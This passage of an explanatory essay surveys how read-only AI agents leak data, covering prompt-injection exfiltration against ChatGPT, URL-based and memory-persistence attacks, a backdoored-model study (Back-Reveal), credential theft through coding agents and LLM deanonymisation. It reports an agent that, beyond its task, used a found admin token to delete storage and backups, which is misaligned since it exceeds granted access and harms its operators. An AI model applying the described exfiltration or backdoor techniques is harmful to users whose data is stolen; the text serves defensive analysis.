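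Radware reported this on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, almost 12 weeks later. Radware (2026) disclosed the attack publicly on 8 January. The company warns in its announcement that attackers are already exploiting companies' lack of insight into what agents do, but the ZombieAgent attacks it describes are its researchers' own demonstrations.

Radware also used ChatGPT's Memory feature, which stores notes about the user for later chats, to continue the theft across conversations. OpenAI had blocked ChatGPT from using Memory after it used a connected service in the same chat, but ChatGPT could still use Memory first and a connected service afterwards. If the user shared a malicious file, ChatGPT saved the attacker's instructions to Memory and followed them before answering each later message. The researchers also altered a stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to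 give misleading medical advice.

Saving these notes is a form of write access, though users may not think of it that way when they connect an agent to their mail. Had the agent been unable to save notes, the attacker could still have stolen data whenever the agent read the malicious email, but could not have left instructions for every later chat or changed the medical history.

This kind of attack can spread even if the agent is banned from sending email. In another demonstration, ChatGPT leaked email addresses from the victim's inbox, and the attacker's server then sent the same malicious email to those addresses.

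### Opening only addresses that are already public

On 28 January 2026, OpenAI described a stricter safeguard. OpenAI has a crawler that records public web addresses without access to anyone's conversations. Before an agent opens an address automatically, the software checks whether that exact address is in the crawler's index. If not, the software either tells the agent to try another website or warns the user that the address may contain information from the conversation.

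This would stop the original ShadowLeak attack, because a newly made address containing an employee's personal details would not be in the index. It would also stop attackers from using other new addresses that the crawler has never seen. OpenAI chose not to rely on a list of trusted websites, partly because many reputable sites have links that redirect visitors elsewhere. A strict list would also produce so many warnings that people would click through them, much as they do with approval prompts.

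OpenAI says Deep Research's searches go through the same check. Without it, an attacker might get the agent to put private data in a search query instead of an address. OpenAI also says that most attacks fail earlier because the model refuses to follow them, and that the check is for cases where the model does follow them.

An agent can still leak data through pages in the index. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger notes that a larger blog probably already has 36 pages in the index, enough for every letter and digit. Its owner could assign a character to each page and have the agent spell out a secret page by page, which OpenAI's technical paper on the safeguard acknowledges. Rehberger, who first reported this kind of leak to OpenAI in 2023, still calls the safeguard a significant improvement.

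He suggests stopping the agent from opening the same address more than once in a session. That would hinder an attacker who has only 36 pages, but not one who has a different page for each character in each position, as in ZombieAgent. Limiting how many pages an agent may open from one site would cap the leak more directly, although an attacker could use several sites. The limit could also block an honest user who wants a report on everything in one large archive.

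OpenAI also offers a setting, Lockdown Mode, that removes live browsing. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, the agent then reads only stored copies of web pages, and no live request leaves OpenAI's network, so the attacker's server receives nothing. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Millions of Eligible Users* lists Deep Research among the tools that the setting disables or restricts. OpenAI considers the setting unnecessary for most people. That seems reasonable for someone researching a holiday, but less so for a lawyer who has connected a mailbox containing clients' letters.

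The agent can still be manipulated with this setting on. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* warns that a prompt injection in a stored page or an uploaded file could still make an answer wrong. Data can also leave by routes other than web browsing. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* describes one in the environment where ChatGPT runs code.

### The Silent Egress experiment

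ShadowLeak showed that such a leak was possible, but its two published success rates come from companies with opposite interests, and neither company stated how many tests it ran. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) measured leakage in a controlled experiment at eBay. They built a simple agent around Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and put an invented secret in its context window. In each test, they gave the agent the same harmless request to summarise a web page. The software fetched the page, which contained an instruction to send the secret to a server the researchers controlled.

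The researchers placed the instruction in the page's title, its description, its main text or the text of a link. They asked for the secret either whole or in four fragments, and the agent reached the page either directly or through redirects. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times. The agent contacted their server in 423 of the 480 runs, or about 88% (the paper's summary gives 89%). It did not contact the server in any of the 120 runs with harmless pages.

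In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's final answer looked like a normal, harmless summary, so a safety check of the answer alone would have missed the leak. This weakens the argument that a person can catch a read-only agent's mistakes by reading its output, especially since the data had already leaked by then. The researchers detected the leaks by recording network requests.

Splitting the secret made each request less suspicious but the attack less reliable. The agent contacted the server in 238 of 240 runs when told to send the whole secret, and in 185 of 240 when told to send fragments. The first request contained sensitive data in 97% of whole-secret runs but 26% of fragment runs, so a filter that examines requests one at a time would catch fewer leaks. But the 26% is a share of all fragment runs, including those in which the agent sent nothing, and it does not show how often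 all four fragments arrived.

The team then tested each defence in 30 runs. Telling the model never to follow instructions from web content reduced successful attacks from 100% to 67%. Marking the web content as untrusted had no effect by itself, and 57% of attacks still succeeded when the two measures were combined. A list of permitted sites stopped every leak. The agent still tried to contact the attacker's server in all 30 runs, but the software refused the requests.

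The experiment favoured the attacker, as Lan and colleagues acknowledge. The secret was already in the context window, the agent had few instructions of its own, and its 7-billion-parameter model was far weaker than the models in leading products. They argue that better models might be more vulnerable because they follow instructions more reliably. ShadowLeak gives some reason to doubt this, since Deep Research refused simple requests much like the ones that worked on Qwen. The 88% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often a current commercial agent would leak. The result for permitted sites probably applies more widely because it doesn't depend on the model, but the attacker's site in the experiment wasn't on the list. An attacker who could use a page or a redirect on a permitted site might still receive the data.

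### Back-Reveal: a fault trained into the model

In ShadowLeak and Silent Egress, an attacker had to place text where the agent would read it. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) studied a model that an attacker tampered with before anyone installed it. Many organisations download open models that others have adapted for a particular field. An attacker could publish a tampered model of this kind that works normally until a user mentions certain topics.

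Zhang and Pei trained this behaviour, which they call Back-Reveal, into three open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. In one example, the trigger was the name of an Alzheimer's drug, which a carer might well mention. When the name appeared, the model looked up what the agent had stored about the user, encoded it, and put it in a request that looked like an ordinary document search. It also answered the user's question, so the user had no obvious reason to suspect anything.

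The trigger worked in more than 94% of attempts for every model and subject area. Triggers of two or more words set off the behaviour by mistake in at most 0.3% of ordinary queries, and the models' scores on a standard conversation test fell by less than 1%. A buyer who tried the model on everyday questions would probably notice nothing wrong.

The attacker's server could also reply with text that prompted the model to ask the user for more details. Zhang and Pei estimate that an attacker could collect about 7.8 of 10 personal details in five turns if users always keep answering, or about 2.6 if users have only a 50% chance of continuing at each turn. They did not measure this with real users.

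Back-Reveal also shows a gap in rules that focus on untrusted content. In the lethal trifecta, the attacker's instructions arrive in something the agent reads. A tampered model can leak data with only two of the three parts, private data and an outbound channel, because the instructions were trained into it. Filtering emails and web pages cannot remove them, and the filters that Zhang and Pei tested on retrieved text did not stop the leak.

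The attack works only if the victim installs the attacker's model and gives it access to both stored personal data and arbitrary servers. Zhang and Pei used invented users in an isolated environment, so their results do not show how common such models are. They recommend checking where a model came from, restricting which servers it can contact, and preventing a single task from both reading private memory and making unrestricted web requests, but they did not test these measures. An agent that runs entirely on a company's own computers, with no outside connection, could not leak data this way even if the model were faulty, but it also could not search the web.

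## Passwords and keys that a reading agent finds

An agent without write access can still read a password or key that grants it. Stealing such a credential is more dangerous than stealing the home address that ShadowLeak exposed, because a thief could use the credential to change records.

### How reading a key can become write access

Most keys and tokens work for whoever holds them. When a cloud service receives a valid key, it checks which account the key belongs to and what that account may do, but usually not who sent it. Since a key is a string of text, anyone who can read it can copy it, and the copy works as well as the original.

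Suppose a small company runs an online shop on rented cloud servers and lets a coding agent read the shop's project folder but not change it.

1. **The agent reads the key.** A developer asks why product photos load slowly. The agent opens the settings, including a file called `.env`, where many projects keep passwords and keys. The shop's cloud key is now in the agent's context window.
2. **The key reaches someone who can use it.** The agent may quote it in an answer that the developer pastes into a public bug report, or a prompt injection may make the agent send it to an attacker in a web request.
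3. **The cloud service accepts the key.** The attacker can send it from any computer, and the request looks as if it came from the shop's own software.
4. **The service does what the key permits.** If the key can only upload photos, the attacker can replace the shop's photos. If it belongs to an administrator, the attacker can delete the customer database, or create a second key that still works after the shop cancels the first.

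The agent never edited a file, so its read-only restriction worked as intended. But it could read a credential with wider permissions than its own. McDaniel (2026) likewise points out in *AI Insider Threat* that an agent with its own carefully limited account can act as someone else by using keys in settings files, logs and open command-line sessions.

An agent can also use a key itself if it has a tool for running commands. NHIMG's *AI agent secret sprawl exposes the real failure in runtime access* describes one such case at the software company PocketOS. A coding agent was working in a staging environment when a credential failed. It searched its workspace for another and found a long-lived token in an unrelated file. The token allowed administrative work, and the agent used it to delete a storage volume and the attached backups in about nine seconds. Customer data was missing until the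 company recovered it.

Unlike the Replit agent, this one got its access to the data from a token it had read. Withholding write access would still have helped if the agent could not send commands to the cloud service. It could then have found the token but not used it, and since no attacker was involved, the volume would probably have survived.

### Login codes and reset links in a mailbox

A mailbox contains credentials that its owner never chose to store there. Many websites email a one-time code when someone signs in, and almost all will email a reset link when someone claims to have forgotten the password. Anyone who opens the link can usually set a new password.

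An attacker who can get data out of a read-only mail summariser could take over the victim's other accounts. The attacker enters the victim's address in a shop's "forgot password" form, and the shop emails the victim a reset link. The attacker also sends the victim an email containing a prompt injection that tells the agent to pass the link on. If the agent reads both emails and has an outbound channel, the attacker gets the link, sets a new password and can place orders in the victim's name.

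This attack has to be quick, because codes often expire within minutes and reset links within hours. So an agent that summarises each message as it arrives is more exposed than one that waits for a question. The victim may notice a reset email that they didn't request. A reset link alone is not enough if the account also requires a code from an app on the victim's phone.

Mail providers could hide sign-in and password-reset messages from agents with little inconvenience to users, who rarely need an agent to read them. But the filter would have to recognise such messages from thousands of websites, and it would miss some.

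### The Copilot CLI test

In October 2026 the security company Adversa AI published a test of GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent. *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can* (Heaton, 2026) describes how the researchers asked the agent to read a single web page in autopilot mode, which lets it carry out steps without stopping to ask. The agent followed instructions hidden in the page, and 28 seconds later the researchers' server received the contents of `.env.prod`, a file that commonly holds the passwords and keys for a project's live systems. Nothing on the screen showed that a file had left the computer.

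One AI model carried out the attack in 50% of attempts, and two others refused. Copilot CLI can choose a model automatically, and Adversa says the user then "does not choose, and does not see" which one is in use. Heaton advises users to pick a model themselves. That would help against this page, but a model that refuses one set of instructions may follow another.

According to GitHub, Copilot CLI can create and modify files and run commands, normally with the user's permission, so it is not a read-only agent. A version without those abilities would have been harder to attack and could have done less damage on the developer's computer, but the theft needed only read access and a way to send data out.

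### Why GitHub did not call it a vulnerability

GitHub declined to treat Adversa's report as a vulnerability. It told the news site The Register that the user had chosen to point the agent at untrusted content.

There is a reasonable case for this. The agent used permissions that the user had granted, in a mode the user had turned on, so it broke none of the product's rules. GitHub had no single fault to repair, because prompt injection affects all language models. Two earlier Copilot flaws were different. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66389* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's vulnerability database, describes a version of Copilot whose web-fetching tool could open files outside the project folder without approval, and rates the flaw's severity at 7.5 out of 10. In 2025 GitHub also fixed CamoLeak, an attack on Copilot Chat that sent data out through GitHub's image-relaying service.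 SecurityWeek reports that GitHub stopped the service from being used to leak sensitive data. CamoLeak was slow, but BlackFog's *CamoLeak* notes that a single short key can be enough to take over a whole cloud environment.

GitHub's position is less convincing as advice to users. Developers constantly ask agents to read documentation and bug reports that strangers wrote, and a user whose model is chosen automatically can't judge how likely it is to resist an injection. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* had already warned that a hidden instruction could expose access tokens and confidential files. On 7 October, a day after The Register's article, Havens (2026) argued on GitHub's blog, in *Secret protection must scale with software*, that coding tools should do more to protect software. That principle is hard to reconcile with leaving this risk to the user.

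### Leaks without an attacker

An agent can expose passwords just by reading more than it needs. *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find a configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all the variables on the computer (the settings that programs use when they run), including live passwords. The assistant repeatedly read entire configuration files over 10 sessions and exposed production passwords and tokens for a human-resources system. Udinmwen notes that agents lack institutional memory and ignore past warnings, so correcting one in the morning may not change what it does in the afternoon.

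A password that an agent reads can end up in many places. Most coding agents use a model on a provider's servers, so they send the provider the contents of the files they read. NHIMG advises security teams to look for an exposed secret in prompt histories, automated build logs, crash reports and any tool that the agent called afterwards. A copy in a provider's log is much less dangerous than one in a criminal's hands, but the company still has to replace the password because it can no longer be sure who has seen it.

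Product features can spread secrets further. When a user tells Claude Code not to ask again about a command, it saves the approval, along with any password in the command, in a settings file on the computer. Developers sometimes publish this file with the rest of a project. According to InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026), the security company Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in such files in public projects and another 1,160 in places such as shared settings, older versions of projects and saved chats with agents.

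Agents that write code can also leak a key by copying it into the code. OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026) reports that the security company GitGuardian counted nearly 29 million secrets exposed on public GitHub pages in 2025, 34% more than the year before. Changes made with AI assistance leaked secrets at twice the rate of changes people made alone. A read-only agent cannot make such changes, so withholding write access prevents a common kind of accidental leak.

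### Malware that used installed AI tools

In August 2025, attackers used AI agents to search for credentials on computers they had already infected. They published malicious versions of Nx, a popular set of software build tools, on npm, the public library of JavaScript packages. When a developer installed one, a script looked for AI coding tools on the computer, including Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. It started them with their permission checks switched off and asked them to list files likely to contain keys, passwords or cryptocurrency wallets. The malware then uploaded what it had collected to a public project in the victim's GitHub account.

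Some of the stolen secrets were GitHub tokens, which attackers later used to make victims' private projects public. Reading those tokens was thus enough to gain the power to change who could see a company's code.

Limiting the AI tools to reading would probably not have helped, because the malware needed them only to search and could already write files and use the network itself. A sandbox that the malware could not switch off would have limited what the tools found, though the malware could still have searched without them.

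GitGuardian's *AI Agents Security for Developers* warns that an agent operates with its user's credentials, but the Shai-Hulud 2 attack found credentials without having to manipulate an AI agent. In its study of the attack, GitGuardian counted 33,185 different secrets from 6,943 infected machines, an average of almost five each. More than half of the machines were automated build servers, not personal laptops. Agents also give malware a place to hide. Heaton describes an npm worm, reported in October 2026, that infected more than 400 packages and ran again whenever a developer started an AI coding session.

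### Are plain files the real fault?

These attacks support the objection that the agent is not to blame. If a company leaves an administrator's key in a plain text file, any malware or dishonest colleague can take it. GitGuardian says that an agent that deleted a database volume "did not create the problem", because the exposure, a key with too many permissions, already existed. GitGuardian sells software for finding exposed secrets, but its argument is sound within limits. Removing the key would protect against every kind of thief, including those who could still take it if only the agent were restricted.

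Developers still have practical reasons for using these files. A program needs its settings when it starts, and eve.gd's *Claude Code can consume, transmit, and compromise your .env files* (2026) calls a `.env` file simple and convenient. Ideally, a developer's computer would hold only test credentials, but smaller services often have no test mode, so the developer has to use a real key.

An agent also makes the same file more dangerous. An outsider who previously had to get malicious software onto the computer or trick its owner may only need to publish a web page if the agent reads both the file and the web. GitGuardian adds that a human developer would probably recognise an old key as unrelated to the task, while an agent trying to fix a problem may use it.

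Some of these keys are in plain files because of agents. Radware's *The New .env* examined the instruction files that developers write for agents and found live keys in some of them. In two-thirds of the projects that leaked a key this way, the key appeared nowhere else in the project's documentation. GitGuardian found another 24,008 secrets in public settings files for MCP, the protocol that connects agents to tools, and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked. The objection is right about the best place to start, but it doesn't show that agents add no risk. The objection also doesn't apply to mailboxes, because websites choose to send codes and reset links there.

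### Which step each remedy breaks

The simplest remedy is to exclude files that contain secrets, so that the agent never reads them. Telling the agent to avoid them is unreliable. In an informal test, the blogger Kevin Roleke told agents never to open `.env`, and they opened it partway through the task. Listing the file in `.gitignore` does not help either, because this only keeps it out of the project's published history. Endor Labs' *Secrets in AI-Generated Code* warns that an assistant can still read the file and copy a live token into new code. An exclusion works only if the software enforces it for commands the agent runs as well as for its reading tools. A sandbox can do this by leaving the credentials outside, as Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* recommends for Docker's own product. The agent then can't check whether a password is wrong, but a developer can give it a copy of the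 file with invented values.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a copied key works. They help most when someone finds a key long after it leaked, such as in an old log. TurboGeek's *29 Million Secrets Leaked* reports that 64% of secrets first leaked in 2022 still worked in 2025. Short-lived credentials give less protection against an attack in progress. In the Copilot CLI test, a key valid for 15 minutes would still have had more than 14 minutes left when it reached the attacker.

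Giving each credential narrow permissions limits the damage an agent can do if it finds one. The token at PocketOS could delete storage unrelated to the agent's task. Aembit, which sells access controls for software, recommends that a credential issued for a staging environment should not work in production. But someone has to work out what each program needs, and permissions that are too tight will interrupt legitimate work.

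A broker is a separate program that holds the key and uses it on the agent's behalf. To look up an order, the agent sends a request to the broker, which adds the key, forwards the request to the shop's database and returns the result. The key never enters the context window, so the agent cannot quote it or send it to anyone. But a manipulated agent can still use the broker to do anything that the broker allows, so a read-only agent's broker should reject every request that would change data. Setting up a broker takes work for each service, and the broker becomes an attractive target because it holds all the keys.

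| Remedy | Step it breaks | Copilot CLI test | PocketOS deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded files | The agent reads the key | Prevented, if the software blocked every way of opening the file | Prevented, if the list included the unrelated file |
| Short-lived credentials | The service accepts a copied key | Not prevented, but the keys would soon expire | Probably prevented, because an old token would have expired |
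| Narrow credentials | The key permits damage | Not prevented, but a thief could do less | Prevented, if the token could not delete storage |
| Broker | The agent reads the key | Prevented for keys that only the broker held | Prevented, if the broker refused deletions |

For most companies, the best first step is to follow Heaton's recommendation to take production keys off developers' computers and leave only development keys. A broker is worth the extra work when a service has no test mode and the agent has to use the real account.

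## Identifying people by combining public information

Facts that are harmless one at a time, such as someone's town, job and birthday, can reveal something sensitive when combined. This is called the mosaic effect. An agent can cause it using only public web pages, without a stolen password or a prompt injection. It is harder for a company to keep an agent away from such facts than from a file of passwords, which is obviously sensitive. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats automated profiling as a different kind of risk from leaks out of AI systems. The person who wants to do harm may also be the user, who was the victim in EchoLeak and ShadowLeak.

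### The mosaic effect in US law

The idea comes from intelligence work, where it is called the "mosaic theory". The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request documents from US government agencies. Agencies used the theory to withhold documents that were harmless by themselves, arguing that an enemy could combine them with others. According to Just Security, they did so more often after the attacks of 11 September 2001. David Pozen's 2005 article, summarised in Free Government Information's *New paper on “The Mosaic Theory”*, was the first to examine the theory in detail. Pozen thought it essentially valid but warned that agencies applied it in ways nobody could disprove, because an official can always suggest that some unknown reader has the information that would make a document harmful.

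In 2010 an appeals court in Washington, D.C., used the same reasoning against the government in *United States v. Maynard*. Police had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for four weeks, and the government argued that anyone could have seen the car on public roads. Berkeley Technology Law Journal's *Privacy Expectations in the Use of GPS Tracking Devices* (2010) quotes the court's reply that the likelihood of anyone observing all the movements was "effectively nil". The court also said that a person's movements taken together can reveal far more than the separate trips do. For example, visiting a clinic every Tuesday suggests a course of treatment in a way that a single visit doesn't. The court held that the tracking was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches by the government.

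In The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Introduces “Mosaic Theory” Of Fourth Amendment*, the law professor Orin Kerr called the ruling potentially revolutionary because police steps that were not searches individually could amount to a search when combined. He did not think the theory could work. One difficulty is deciding how many steps are too many.

When the Supreme Court reviewed the case as *United States v. Jones* (2012), it agreed that the police had carried out a search, but on the narrower ground that they had physically attached the device to the car. Justices Alito and Sotomayor wrote separate opinions that supported some version of the mosaic approach. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Court held that police carry out a search even if they obtain only a short period of someone's phone location history from Google, so courts no longer have to decide how much of that kind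 of data makes a mosaic. But the Fourth Amendment restricts only the government, so it doesn't stop a private person from using a research agent to investigate a neighbour.

### How many facts single out one person

Bits measure how much an agent's choice of web address can reveal, and also how close a set of facts comes to identifying someone. Each bit halves the number of people who fit, so singling out one person among 8 billion takes about 33 bits (log₂ 8,000,000,000). A fact that is true of a fraction *p* of people supplies log₂(1/*p*) bits.

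Suppose an anonymous forum user mentions in different posts over several years that she lives in a certain German town of 40,000 people, works as a pharmacist and was born on 14 March.

| Fact | Share of the remaining people it fits | Bits | People who still fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in the town | 1 in 200,000 | 17.6 | 40,000 |
| Works as a pharmacist | 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | 40 |
| Birthday on 14 March | 1 in 365 | 8.5 | Probably only her |

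The three facts supply about 36 bits, slightly more than needed to identify one person. There is still about a 10% chance that at least one of the other 39 pharmacists shares her birthday. Her year of birth would almost certainly distinguish her from anyone who does.

Adding up the bits can mislead because attributes overlap. If one person in 80 speaks German, that fact alone supplies 6.3 bits, but it adds almost nothing about someone who lives in a German town. A full date of birth supplies about 14.8 bits if the person could be any age up to 80. It supplies one bit less for a pharmacist if all pharmacists are within a 40-year age range, because the job has already ruled out half the possible years. Unusual combinations supply more bits than the sum. Learning that a woman is a grandmother narrows the search only a little if she is 70, but a great deal if she is 35.

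Real populations give similar results. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that postcode, birth date and gender were enough to single out 87% of people in the United States. However, someone still has to link that unique combination to a name, for example by finding a pharmacy's staff page and a sports club's birthday greetings and noticing that they concern the same woman as the forum posts.

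### Matching anonymous accounts to names

Language models can infer personal details from what people post online and can also work out who those people are. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) showed that models could infer people's location, occupation and income from their online posts with high accuracy. Lermen and colleagues later tested whether models could also identify the people.

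In their first experiment, the researchers used 338 members of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. The researchers could therefore check the results against each member's real identity. A model summarised each member's comments, and the researchers removed names, account names and personal web addresses from the summary but kept details such as institutions and interests. An agent then searched the web, compared possible matches and either named one person or gave no answer.

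The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 people (67% recall). It named the wrong person 25 times, so 90% of its answers were right (its precision). Each profile cost between $1 and $4. The agent only searched and read, so a read-only agent could do the same.

Results varied with what people had written about. The agent identified only 25% of the 36 Reddit users who had asked for career advice, probably because many of their posts were about ordinary software work and did not mention an employer or project.

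Those people had all made their identities public somewhere. The researchers also tested the agent on 33 scientists whose interviews Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent appears to have identified nine of them correctly, though the researchers could not fully confirm the matches. The sample is small, but it is closer to a real case because Anthropic had tried to protect the scientists' identities.

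A second experiment used fixed lists, which made it possible to compare methods. The researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for their owners among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. A model extracted biographical details from each account. Software then compared the details as lists of numbers, as many RAG systems do, and picked the 100 accounts closest to each LinkedIn profile. One model chose the best match from these, and a stronger model checked it and gave it a confidence score. An attacker can ignore low-scoring matches to get fewer but more reliable names.

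| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older statistical method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Number lists only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Number lists and model reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The older method comes from a 2008 study in which Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. For the new test, Lermen and colleagues gave it 332 fixed attributes, such as cities, companies and programming languages, and it gave rare ones more weight. It failed almost completely, which shows that it works badly on ordinary text. These people may still have been identifiable before language models, since a patient investigator could have used the same clues.

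A third experiment measured the mosaic effect more directly. The researchers split each Reddit user's comments about films into two profiles, then tried to match the profiles using only the films mentioned and the user's opinions of those films. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users who mentioned one film in both profiles and 48.1% of those who mentioned ten or more.

### Limits of the test sets

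The Hacker News members had linked their accounts to their real names, so they probably took less care than people who want to stay anonymous. Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall figures may be too high for this reason. They argue that the share of wrong guesses should be similar for other people, which is plausible but hard to check.

Every person in the LinkedIn test had an account on the list, but a real attacker often doesn't know whether a given person has one there. Suppose a tool checks 10,000 accounts, of which only 100 belong to people on the attacker's list. It names 60 of those 100 correctly and two wrongly, but it also gives a name for 5% of the other 9,900, which adds 495 mistakes. About 11% of the names it gives are then correct, compared with 97% if every account had belonged to someone on the list.

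An attacker can respond by accepting only the most confident matches. In another test on Reddit, Lermen and colleagues estimated that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their method could still identify about 9% of the people who had one, with 90% of the matches it accepted being correct. But they had created the matching accounts by splitting single accounts into earlier and later halves, which may resemble each other more than two accounts that someone deliberately keeps separate.

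The models may also have seen some of these posts in training. Lermen and colleagues point out that more reasoning improved the results, so memory cannot explain everything, but it may be enough to identify some people. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Iyyer (2026) gave models a single text with no web access, tools or list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews that had never been public, all written for a 2020 machine-learning conference. Success depended on how much of an author's writing had been in the training data. Removing web search would therefore do little to protect people who have published a lot, though this method is much less of a risk to people who have written little.

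### Dossiers on named people

An attacker who already has a person's name can use an agent to find out more about them. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) built an agent that writes a dossier on a person from sources anyone can query online. Volunteers who checked their own dossiers estimated how long a human would need to do the same work, and the median estimate was 30 hours.

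In one dossier, the agent worked out a home address from a family's email domain, which contained the initials of the street name followed by the house number. The volunteer did not think the address was anywhere online. In another dossier, the agent compared the dates of two relationships and found that they overlapped.

The researchers also hired three private detectives and gave them and the agent 88 questions about seven volunteers. Antipov (2026) reports in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* that the detectives answered 55% correctly at an average cost of $284 per investigation. The agent matched them for $16, and reached 78% when it could spend $70. Seven people is a very small sample. The detectives also could not interview witnesses or visit places as they normally might, so the comparison is better evidence about the price of online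 research than about detective work in general.

The dossiers also contained mistakes. Almost 97% of the volunteers found at least one, although in a closer check of 20 dossiers, only about 3% of the statements were false. The agent once mistook a pet cat's Facebook page for that of a volunteer's sister. Other errors could damage a person's reputation, and they are easy to believe in a long dossier that is mostly right. A person investigated in secret has no opportunity to correct them.

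### Files that employees could open but never found

The same thing can happen inside an organisation. Many companies store files in shared folders that more people can open than anyone intended. A manager may share a salary spreadsheet with "everyone in the company" because that is the quickest way to send it to two colleagues. Hundreds of employees can then open it, but none of them knows it exists. If one of them asks an AI assistant what a fair salary would be, the assistant may search everything the employee can read, find the spreadsheet and quote it.

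The assistant has respected every permission. Microsoft says Copilot retrieves only what an employee may open, but that safeguard depends on the permissions being right. The mistake in the permissions did little harm before the company installed the assistant.

Correcting the spreadsheet's permissions solves that problem, but an assistant can also combine files whose permissions are all correct. Suppose an employee asks why repairs to a branch office have stopped. The assistant finds a budget for next year that omits the branch, a lease that ends in June, and a calendar entry for a meeting between the branch manager and an employment lawyer. It answers that the company is probably closing the branch. No document contains this conclusion, and the employee had good reason to have access to all three. File permissions cannot prevent this kind of inference because they apply to one file at a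 time.

How often this happens will depend on how a company stores its files and what its employees ask. Bot Mutiny's *Harvard Study Reveals AI Smartphone Privacy Leakage* (2026) gives some idea of how much a model can infer from ordinary personal data. In the study it describes, 465 people installed an app that could read their photos, calendars, contacts and location. A language model often drew accurate and invasive conclusions about the phones' owners and the people around them, including about their health and political beliefs, though some guesses were wrong. The app only needed permission to read, which people give to many apps.

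### Has the agent disclosed anything new?

One reply is that the agent has revealed nothing, since anyone could already have read each item. Some D.C. Circuit judges (2010) made this argument when they objected to the *Maynard* ruling, writing that a person's movements on public roads are no less public because nobody sees them all. They also asked at what point public movements would become private, which is a fair question for any theory based on quantity.

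The agent has not broken into anything, as the reply says, but combining existing evidence still revealed new information. Nobody had published the fact that the branch was closing, and the volunteer's home address was apparently not online in readable form. In the study by Paleka and colleagues, some of the evidence was not properly public, because the agent could use services that search data from past leaks.

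A practical objection to the reply is that the effort of collecting public information used to protect people. US law calls this protection "practical obscurity". The Court of Justice of the European Union relied on a similar idea in 2014, when it ordered Google to remove a 1998 newspaper notice about a man's debts from its search results, though the notice itself could stay online. Investigating 10,000 people would cost $2.84 million at the detectives' average cost per person and $160,000 at the agent's. At the lower price, many more people could afford to collect the same facts, and they would have less reason to choose their targets carefully.

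This argument explains why easy searching matters, but not which searches are wrong. Easier searching also helps a journalist investigating a corrupt official, or someone trying to find a lost relative. If effort were all that mattered, every better search tool would threaten privacy.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum offered a more precise test in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). In her view, passing on information violates privacy if it breaks the norms of the setting in which the information was shared. The test considers the subject, sender and recipient of the information, its type, and the terms on which it is shared. The pharmacist may tell other patients on a forum about her diabetes, while her employer lists her name on its website and her sports club congratulates her on her birthday. Each is appropriate in its setting. A dossier that gives her employer the diagnosis violates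 her privacy, because she shared it with other patients for support. It would still be appropriate for her to show the same posts to her doctor.

Contextual integrity is the best answer to the claim that combining public information discloses nothing new, because it does not depend on the facts having been secret. It is much harder to apply in software, because people disagree about the norms of a public forum, and an agent that finds a post usually has little information about the terms on which its author wrote it. A company can apply the test to decide which uses to forbid, but still needs a way to enforce its decision.

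### Limits on queries, purpose and output

Websites can limit how quickly a program reads their pages and restrict bulk downloads. These limits protect against mass identification by making it harder to compare tens of thousands of accounts. They do little to protect a single target, because an agent that reads 40 pages about one person looks much like an ordinary visitor. Query limits are more useful in a company's own systems, where the company can, for instance, check why an employee has asked an assistant about the same colleague 50 times.

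Limits on what an agent may be used for are harder to enforce. AI companies can train models to refuse requests to unmask people, but Lermen and colleagues doubt that this will work, because an attacker can split the job into summarising, searching and ranking, all of which look harmless. Refusals still help against users who would not bother to split up the job. A refusal might have prevented a case that CyberScoop reports, in which xAI's chatbot Grok revealed the legal name and address of an adult film actress who had used a stage name since 2012. She said that the name had not been public before and that other AI systems then spread it across the internet.

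Laws can restrict what governments and companies do with dossiers, even when the software allows more, but they are less effective against an anonymous stalker. Inside an organisation, the most reliable way to keep an agent to its purpose is to let it read only what that purpose requires. An assistant that answers questions about holidays and sick pay can work from a dozen policy documents without searching the whole company's files. But employees who want one assistant that can find anything will consider this a serious loss.

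Limits on output can hide names or addresses in an agent's answer, but they fail if the answer contains enough other facts for the user to identify the person, as with the three facts about the pharmacist. Removing identifying details before publication can work better when one organisation controls the text. In *The Text Beside the Image*, Maier (2026) tested 15 detection programs on medical documents and concluded that replacing the identifying details had become "very safe" if a hospital combines enough programs. No single organisation controls years of forum posts, and strangers have already copied many of them.

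Withholding write access does not prevent an agent from identifying people, though it can delay what follows. If an agent compiles 1,000 dossiers but cannot send messages or post online, the user has to send the 1,000 personalised scam emails or publish an address, or use another program to do it. This gives a careless or impulsive user time to reconsider, but it is only a small obstacle for a determined one.

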